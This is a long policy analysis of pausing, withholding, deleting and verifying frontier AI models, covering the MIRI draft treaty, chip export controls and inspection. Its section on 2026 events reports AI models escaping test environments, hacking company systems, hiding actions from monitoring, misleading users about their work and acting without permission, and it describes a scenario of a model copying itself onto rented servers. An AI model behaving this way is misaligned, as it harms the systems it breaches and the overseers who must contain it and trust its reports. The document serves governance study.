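| Withdraw a deployed model | Uses that customers already rely on | Yes, while the holder keeps the weights | Yes for the public service, no for internal use |
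| Destroy the weights | The holder's ability to run that model | No, but it can train a similar one | Not with confidence |

A duty to secure the weights leaves the developer free to use the model, but every other duty short of destroying the model depends on it, because restrictions on customers do little once someone has stolen the weights. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, US companies are still far from able to keep out a hostile state. The group therefore thinks a developer that slows down while improving its security could end up further ahead of China than one that races, since China might get the racing developer's models almost as soon as they exist.

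Restricting who can use a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but this relies on the public version refusing dangerous requests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that users could still get around frontier models' safeguards fairly easily. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

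A developer that withholds a model can still use it to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have a model before its developer's researchers could rely on it, and any acceleration from using AI to develop AI would build up more slowly.

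The AI Futures Project says the simplest way to stop training is to make a company use all its computing power to answer outside customers' requests. Auditors would then check what the chips are doing and would not have to judge which research is dangerous. A company could still generate training data in advance, and its staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. If the rule reserved only 70% of the chips for customers, a company could also ask a friendly customer to produce training data and then buy it. The group would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data, and would give auditors the same access as a trusted employee.

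Physical inspection would add to this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. It likens an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison fits a run that occupies a data centre for months, but inspectors could more easily miss a short round of post-training on chips that also serve customers.

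Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has withdrawn a model from service, because customers can no longer reach it. But the developer could still run the model internally or sell a lightly altered version under another name. Inspectors would have to examine the developer's servers to rule out either.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

Destruction is the only duty meant to take a model away from its holder for good. It is hard to ensure because the weights are a computer file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The holder will have backups, and copies wherever it serves customers. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Astra model through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as its own, so an inspector may have to search more than one company's buildings.

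An inspector can partly verify that a holder has deleted a model. She can check the file's digital fingerprint against the holder's records to make sure that it is the real model and not a decoy. She can also have the holder fill a drive with random data and read all of it back, which proves that the drive has no room left for the weights. But neither check covers a drive she doesn't know about, so to prove that the model is gone, the holder would have to account for every place where a copy could be.

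A developer may not control every copy of its model. A thief may have one, or the model may have copied itself. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a frontier system breaks out of its developer's security and copies itself onto many rented servers. The developer could then honestly delete every copy it has, and the model would still exist.

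Controls on chips can limit what someone does with a hidden copy. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s are far too few for a commercial service or a frontier training run, but together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, roughly enough to run one copy of the trillion-weight model. One copy might be enough for a patient attacker to look for software flaws.

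A developer that deletes a model keeps its training data, code and staff, so it can build a similar one. Rebuilding also gets cheaper with time. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the cost of matching GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million that year to $450,000 by 2022. A developer that deletes a badly behaved model also loses the chance to study what went wrong.

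A developer cannot recall weights it has published. A court can order a hosting site to take the file down, which prevents some new downloads. But people who already have the file can pass it on privately, and some will have modified versions whose fingerprints no longer match the original.

### The case for starting with holders

Only a few developers hold the capability. Three companies are easier to inspect than thirty, and one government has jurisdiction over all three. These developers also created the risk and profit from it, and pollution law often makes polluters pay on similar grounds. Those are good grounds for holding a developer responsible for the danger its own model adds, but weaker grounds for holding it responsible for danger that another developer would have introduced a few months later anyway.

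Holders can probably afford some restraint too. A company that stops training can keep selling the models it has. Its revenue might even rise for a while if it uses its training chips to serve customers, but its product would become outdated and customers could leave for a rival that kept training.

Holders can also act before any treaty exists. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down now with almost no preparation, although some versions of the rule might need Congress. A treaty would take longer, partly because the United States and China would have to agree on auditors. The group expects some benefits even if China doesn't join at first. China might follow, auditors would gain experience that a later treaty could use, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

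Most campaigners for a pause want more than this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the pause supporter complains that critics keep attacking a unilateral pause, which almost nobody wants. The supporter quotes the activist group Pause AI, which asks mainly for a treaty that China also signs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which also asked the US government to support an international effort.

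### How much time a pause buys

The main objection to a duty on holders alone is that followers catch up. Suppose that the leader stops for P months, and that the nearest follower lags by L months and does not slow down. For the first L months, nobody improves on the leader's best model. If the leader restarts in that time, the pause has held the frontier back by P months. If it doesn't, the follower draws level in month L and then builds what the leader would have built, L months late. So:

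delay to the frontier ≤ the smaller of P and L

If the leading developer pauses for 12 months and its nearest rival is seven months behind, the pause delays the frontier by seven months. The rival advances the frontier during the last five months, so the former leader restarts five months behind. A six-month pause would delay the frontier by six months and leave the leader one month ahead.

These figures are upper limits, because a leader that restarts may make up some of the lost time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI pauses, assumes that a paused developer's stock of chips keeps growing, so the developer reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would have had without the pause. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that large amounts of computing power could build up unused during a long international pause, and that progress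 might then be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

The result depends heavily on who has to stop, because that determines which follower is nearest. The table shows the effect of a 12-month stop. The one-month lag between American laboratories is an illustrative figure, based on how close together the leaders released their models in mid-2026.

| Who stops for 12 months | Nearest developer still going | Time it needs to catch up | Delay to the frontier |
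|---|---|---|---|
| One US laboratory | Another US laboratory | about 1 month | 1 month |
| All US laboratories | A Chinese one that keeps its speed | 7 months | 7 months |
| All US laboratories | A Chinese one that slows without US models to copy | about 12 months (AI Futures Project) | 12 months |
| All US and Chinese laboratories | One in another country | about 24 months (Scher and colleagues) | 12 months |

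A duty on one laboratory therefore does almost nothing to slow the frontier, even if it makes that laboratory safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This is close to the seven months in the second row because both estimates treat the follower's lag as the time it needs to catch up. They add that if the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

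The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States alone halted development. Chinese developers would then have no new American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to borrow.

Gan turns this idea into an equation. The follower's progress each month is the sum of two parts:

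follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part, diffusion, covers what the follower learns from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so the follower makes up almost 11% of the remaining gap this way each month. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion. Catching up takes 12 months, rather than the just under eight it would take at the opening speed, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. With Gan's numbers, a follower that learned nothing from the leader would need about 20 months. A follower that starts six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months.

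Gan's model takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so its result doesn't independently confirm the one-year estimate. The 81% is the amount of diffusion that would make the two consistent, and nobody has measured it. Gan does show how the catch-up time would change if a holder cut off distillation or the follower got more chips.

If followers depended almost completely on the leader, a duty on American holders might slow everyone. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, makes this argument and says no treaty would then be necessary. The essay calls the idea speculation without much evidence, and notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It proposes measuring how much of each non-American model derives from the public abilities of American models, which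 would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

Some dependence on American models seems very likely, so six months is probably a little low for a US-only halt, and six to twelve months is a reasonable range. Six months could help a great deal if software companies used it to repair flaws before a cyber capability spread, but it would not help much if the aim were to learn how to control superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, because the second-place country would catch up and carry on.

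The same post warns that if only the cautious stop, less cautious developers take the lead. Gan finds a similar problem in two of the rules the AI Futures Project favours: a monthly ceiling on the risk each company may run and the ban on using recent models for AI research. Both lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, but in Gan's model they raise the overall chance of one. They slow the leader most at the end, when its systems are most capable and dangerous, which lets the follower catch up then. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for customers and safety work spreads the delay more evenly. The model uses a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from the AI Futures Project's example, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

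*Mutually Assured Deregulation* questions whether a lead in AI is worth protecting, arguing that early advantages don't last because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly. It cites DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 after reportedly spending $6 million on training, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. If a lead will disappear anyway, the developer that holds it gives up less by pausing. But this also weakens the case for pausing alone, because the pause delays the capability for less time when others catch up quickly. American developers have also kept a lead over Chinese ones since 2023 by continuing to advance, even though rivals soon matched each advance.

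### What holders did in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, though no treaty or law required it. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises graded tasks) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Standart reports that the pause followed an incident discovered in July, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) instead links the pause to security risks that OpenAI found in the upcoming Astra model. Both may have contributed. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

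The September pause was broader and lasted 11 days. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, barred internet access, and restarted training on 1 October.

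OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. If a treaty had required the pause, other governments would have wanted someone outside OpenAI to check the repairs before the restart, and to be told of the restart on the day it happened.

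OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it cancelled the planned October release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The model misled users about what it had done more often than its predecessor did. It also started tasks without permission and tried to reach outside tools when this might not be safe. But OpenAI kept the model, and it expects to train new GPT-6 models from the same base and to study what caused the problems, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI set no end date for withholding this version, but it still holds most of the underlying capability.

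Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Other training could continue during the pause. A month before the post, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

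The restriction on cyber capabilities has lasted longer than any of the pauses. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists a version with fewer restrictions over time, so that they can confirm flaws and analyse malicious software. This arrangement is close to the second duty in the table above. OpenAI chooses the specialists and can change the terms.

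Rivals didn't visibly slow down in response. Reuters reported Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Developers finish most of a model's training well before release, so these dates don't reveal what Anthropic and Google were training during the pause. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's restraint, but it followed Anthropic's own security failures.

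By the arithmetic above, OpenAI's two pauses could have delayed the frontier by at most 25 days, even if OpenAI was leading and had no rival close behind. The pauses were meant to keep OpenAI's models contained, and 11 days was enough to find and close several escape routes. They are good evidence that a developer with the capability can stop quickly when it wants to, but much less evidence about whether it would stop for a year, while competitors kept working, because its model was dangerous in other people's hands.

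### A freeze on new data centres

A bill before the US Congress would impose a duty on the whole of one country that already holds the capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly lifts the ban. That legislation would have to cover electricity bills, environmental harm, federal oversight of AI and jobs lost to automation, among other things.

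The bill would limit dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Existing data centres could go on training and running any model, including the most dangerous ones. The moratorium would limit growth for every American developer, whether or not it holds a frontier capability. Companies with large data centres could keep them, but newcomers could not build any, so American followers that need to build might lose more than the three leaders.

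Opponents object that a moratorium would let China catch up. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China" and agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The United States would probably not lose its lead in computing power immediately. The Institute for Progress estimated that American training compute was about 16 times China's. If American capacity stayed flat and China's doubled every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes, China would need two years to draw level. It would probably need longer because it has trouble getting advanced chips. But China could catch up in capability well before then.

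The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips and other AI hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, as International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) reports. This addresses the objection directly, because a follower with fewer chips does less research of its own, and in Gan's model a follower that does less research takes longer to catch up. The export limits might also discourage American companies from moving planned construction to countries with weaker rules.

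When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Its prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). Much of their case was about electricity costs and pollution, so some supporters might accept a law that addressed those without limiting AI capabilities. President Trump wants more data centres, so the bill would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

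## Promises by every developer not to acquire the capability

If only the developers that hold a dangerous capability pause, they can delay the frontier only until the nearest follower catches up. A promise by every developer binds the followers too. Each member state promises that nobody under its jurisdiction will build or obtain the capability, whether or not anyone there is close to having it. The most detailed example for AI is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has yet, so no state would already have what the treaty bans when it joined. The treaty would still affect the developers of today's best models very differently from everyone else.

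### What the promise covers

In a full undertaking, the state promises that its developers will not build the capability, seek it, receive it from someone else, or help others get it.

A ban on building the capability has to cover post-training and distillation as well as pre-training. A ban on seeking it covers unfinished attempts, so an inspector who finds a forbidden training run can stop it halfway. A ban on receiving it covers buying, stealing or downloading a model's weights. Downloads are the hardest to police because one person with a good internet connection can download weights at home, so in practice a promise not to receive weights depends on somebody else's promise not to publish them.

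Help with prohibited research can come from several countries at once. Article VIII of the draft lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing such research, and supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three countries would have to stop its part of the work.

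A state passes these duties on through its own law. The draft requires each state to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted areas, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The United States has precedents for such laws. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. Nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban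 on AI research would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

Some of these duties are stricter than others. A state that joined the draft would have to "ensure" that every large group of AI chips on its territory is in a declared facility, so it would be in breach if a company hid one, even if the police had searched hard for it. For small batches of chips, it would promise only "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody collects enough of them to matter.

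### How the MIRI draft works

Article I bars each state from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from allowing anything that materially advances toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so Article II presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer that broke the limits could not defend itself by showing a permitted purpose, although the owner of a toxic chemical can do so under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

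The limits in Article IV apply to computation because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They divide training runs into three sizes. Small runs need no permission. For a medium-sized run, the developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector who are both on site. Large runs are banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so new models would have to use less computation than many existing ones.

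Article V would require any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days, each state would register the location, type, number and connections of all such chips, with serial numbers where it has them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, and a large data centre could stay where it is, but a small company might have to move its chips to a shared building and use them remotely.

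The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them, mainly because better methods would make the other limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. By their figures, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the banned amount of training. After three years of improvement at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide which of the restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

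States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members without special permission. They could still rent chips in member states under supervision, though Scher and colleagues say members could also cut off rentals and access to models. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors see them disabled.

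### Existing models and the two vetoes

The draft lets people keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more computation than the new limit allows. Many have open weights, so no government could stop people using them. The draft instead limits how much anyone can change them. It treats all further training of an existing model as post-training and bans it above a tenth of the main limit. It doesn't limit techniques that don't change the weights, such as better prompts, so developers would probably compete harder on those.

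The cap on post-training looks difficult to enforce. An unregistered group of 16 H100s would need two years for a banned pre-training run, long enough for most people to give up or get caught. At the same rate, it would reach the post-training cap in only about ten weeks. The chips would have to hold the model and everything needed to train it, so they couldn't fully train the largest models, but they could train a smaller open-weight model. This gap is serious because post-training may now use more of the leading developers' computation than pre-training does.

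The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which, at first, only they have seats, and its decisions would need the consent of both. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body. Each would have an inspector who could refuse a medium-sized training run anywhere, so a laboratory in France or India would need American and Chinese approval for such a run. Other members could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed to it, even if every other member objected. The Council could admit more countries if both founders agreed.

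| | United States and China | Other members | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing models | Yes, with large clusters monitored | Yes, with large clusters monitored | Yes, but members may cut off chips and access |
| Train a large new model | No | No | No right to, and members may use force to stop it |
| Buy AI chips | Normally yes, with tracking | Normally yes, with tracking | Normally no |
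| Buy chip-making equipment | Only if both agree | Only if the United States and China agree | Normally no |
| Change the rules | Each has a veto | May make suggestions | No say |

The vetoes also weaken enforcement against the two most powerful members. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consent, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Guizhou. The draft instead relies on each country to watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to pass both of them everything it learned. Any member with credible evidence could also act on its own against a violator and justify itself to the Council afterwards, though between two nuclear powers this option would serve mainly as a threat.

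Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic. They argue that no agreement on AI can work without these two countries, and that the rules can change faster to keep up with the technology when fewer governments have to agree. They are probably right about speed, but the other members would have to accept limits they cannot vote on, set by the two countries most able to break them.

### Non-acquisition, disarmament or grandfathering?

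The draft's undertaking on superintelligence itself is purely a promise not to acquire it. The closest precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for banning a technology in advance is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people. They consider it too weak a model because it doesn't stop anyone from developing such a weapon by accident.

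The draft treaty mostly grandfathers existing models. No developer has to delete anything, so the treaty isn't disarmament. The leading developers would have to stop building larger models, as they would under a holder duty, but followers would also have to stop, while still behind. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one when the treaty takes effect. It cannot train a new model as large as the American developer's, and the post-training cap and the research restrictions block the other main ways to catch up. The American developer keeps its better model for as long as the treaty lasts.

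The leading developer also makes a sacrifice, because it gives up any prospect of extending its lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But the developer's existing lead keeps some value if its rivals can't catch up.

The comparison is even less favourable to China in chips, where it is further behind. The draft would let China import chip-making equipment only with American consent and would restrict its research on better chips. The same research rules would apply to Nvidia, but Nvidia already has the better chips. These chip rules might be a bigger obstacle to Chinese membership than the limits on models.

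Grandfathering also leaves existing dangers in place. The draft would let the three holders in the cyber example keep running their model. Scher and colleagues accept this because the models that existed in August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much. They say that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspection. To deal with a model like GPT-6 Astra, a government would therefore have to add restrictions on users, or another duty on holders, to the draft's limits on training.

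### Chips for certified states

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes a less sweeping proposal, to reserve powerful chips for well-regulated states. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips would agree not to export large quantities of them to any state that a new international agency has not certified.

The agreement would build on existing American export controls in four steps. First, every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its owner. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. Second, auditors check a random sample of chips, and if one is missing, the last registered owner is responsible. Third, manufacturers build controls into the chips themselves. One control checks a chip's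 location by timing its answer to a signal, since a more distant chip takes longer to reply. Another slows or stops the chip unless it keeps receiving digital permission. Fourth, the exporting countries withhold chips from any state that stays outside the agency's rules.

Belfield's agreement would let a developer in a certified state train a model of any size, as long as the developer followed the safety rules. The agreement limits who may approach the frontier and under what supervision, while the MIRI draft stops everyone from advancing it. Certification is the better option for a middle power that wants its own AI industry.

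Belfield expects controls on AI chips to work mainly because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. Few companies make them, too. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The controls would also affect very little ordinary trade, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

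In 2024, Belfield also claimed that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate counts against the first claim, and Meituan's training run on Chinese chips counts against the second. Belfield says his proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for large data centres. Chip denial still seems able to slow a state that wants to reach the frontier by itself, but it would do much less to keep that state from a capability already in a downloadable model.

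### Denial without a promise

Some non-holders, such as terrorists and other rogue actors, will never sign a promise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims its non-proliferation measures at them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and make developers build safeguards into publicly available models.

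Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect non-proliferation to make the great powers restrain each other. They rely on deterrence for that, since a state that tried to dominate through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The United States and China could therefore work together to keep chips and weights away from terrorists without agreeing on limits to their own AI development. This requires less trust than the MIRI draft does, but it leaves the most capable developers free to continue until a rival decides to attack.

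Promising not to acquire a capability and being denied it by suppliers can have the same effect on a developer for a while. But a state that promises has agreed to be checked, usually gets something in return, and breaks the law if it cheats. A state that is denied the capability has no duty to let inspectors in, and it doesn't violate the arrangement by designing its own chips. Denial is quicker because it doesn't need the target's consent, but it lasts only as long as the suppliers stay united and the target has no substitute. It also gives the target a strong reason to find a substitute.

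By late 2026, governments had mostly acted by denying access to chips or models. The US rules of November 2026 covered chips and remote access to them, and the tighter rental rules work against Chinese companies whether or not China has promised anything. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June 2026 withheld the models themselves but left foreign users' chips alone. The people affected by either measure had not promised to avoid any capability, and they remained free to get it elsewhere.

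The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 is a promise among suppliers to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The signatories, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, did not promise to forgo any AI capability of their own. They could become the core of something like Belfield's agreement, because they include several countries whose consent it would need. To do so, they would have to offer outsiders a way to qualify for chips and accept inspection themselves.

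Under the MIRI draft, members promise not to acquire the capability, and everyone else is denied chips, which is partly meant to give states a reason to join. Membership is therefore less voluntary than it looks, because a government whose hospitals and banks depend on imported AI chips would find it very hard to stay out.

### Why it costs more to check everyone

Verifying a promise not to acquire something largely means searching for things that should not be there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its models the way it says, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

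A duty on three holders involves all four tasks, but the inspectors know which companies to visit and can concentrate on their sites. If every developer promises not to acquire the capability, inspectors have to look for hidden data centres in every member state, including states that have never had an AI developer. That search would account for most of the extra cost.

The number of developers also makes it harder to keep the whole agreement safe. Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of cheating without getting caught in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

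1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

With thirty, it is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

To bring the risk for thirty developers back down to 6%, inspectors would have to cut the chance for each one from 2% to about 0.2%. The 2% is only an illustration, and most non-holders lack the chips or staff to try. But one success may be enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement, especially if the cheat then publishes the weights.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether developers are complying. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. Inspectors would use the sensor readings alongside a sample of the developer's own records. They would rerun some of the declared work on computers they trust to see whether it gives the same result, then compare the total declared work with the power readings. If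 the chips used much more electricity than the declared work needs, they were probably doing something else as well. The other three checks rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The human methods could start soon, but the equipment is much less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around it until research advances substantially. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips needs two to five more years of development, and would keep inspectors permanently on site until then. Permanent inspection is practical for a few dozen very large data centres, but it becomes expensive if every university cluster must be inspected too.

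Small sites are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. Their limit is 16, which they admit will be challenging. Baker and colleagues' methods are for overseeing thousands of chips running for several months, so they would work far better for checking the frontier developers than for finding someone fine-tuning a downloaded model in an office.

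Inspectors verifying a universal agreement wouldn't have to begin by searching every country, because they could count chips at the few factories that nearly all advanced chips pass through. They could also monitor the people with the right skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people essential to frontier work number in the hundreds. A government could interview many of them and notice if several suddenly vanished from public life. These methods would probably catch a large secret project, but they would be much less effective against a small team working on a new training method with ordinary computers.

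Companies will also worry that inspections could expose their secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. AI developers have at least as much to protect, and a developer without the capability might suspect that inspectors from a leading country had come to learn how far behind it was. The MIRI draft limits short-notice inspections to 20 a year in any one country. That could be enough for a country with two or three frontier developers, but if China had more than 20 suspects, inspectors could not visit each of them every year.

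### Does the promise freeze the leaders' advantage?

Many governments outside the leading group see a non-acquisition promise as a way to keep them out. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

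Middle powers have made similar complaints, including some that are close to Washington. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on the number of AI chips that most countries could import, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. India had already refused this type of bargain when it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its officials called "nuclear apartheid".

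Belfield expects critics to say the same of his agreement and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, as states that might resent it. He argues that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to earn back access. That is a fair point about the starting position, but it is less persuasive to a government that regards the existing controls as illegitimate.

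The usual reply to the fairness objection is that a non-holder gives up less than a holder. A non-holder has no product to withdraw or customers to lose, and it saves the money it would have spent trying to catch up. Belfield expected the cost of a frontier training run to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which is more than almost any company can afford. A country that could never have afforded such a run loses very little by promising not to attempt it.

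A non-holder may also be safer when fewer developers have the capability. If thirty developers have a tool that finds and exploits software flaws, any of their customers could attack a small country's power grid. There are fewer possible attackers if only three have it and guard it well. This argument is strongest for superintelligence, if MIRI is right that an uncontrolled one would threaten everybody regardless of who built it. In that case, a state that forgoes superintelligence loses nothing it could have used and gains whatever protection comes from others doing the same.

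The reply is weaker for capabilities that people can control, because the non-holder, though safe from new attackers, is still exposed to the holders and relies on them for access to a useful technology. That access can end, as it did in the June suspension, and a government that had given up its own programme in exchange for it would then have neither. Such a government could reasonably ask for a guarantee that would last even if the holder's government changed its policy, such as a stock of chips on its own soil or a right to leave the agreement if supplies stop. Under the MIRI draft, a state that left for this reason would also have to give up its large chip clusters.

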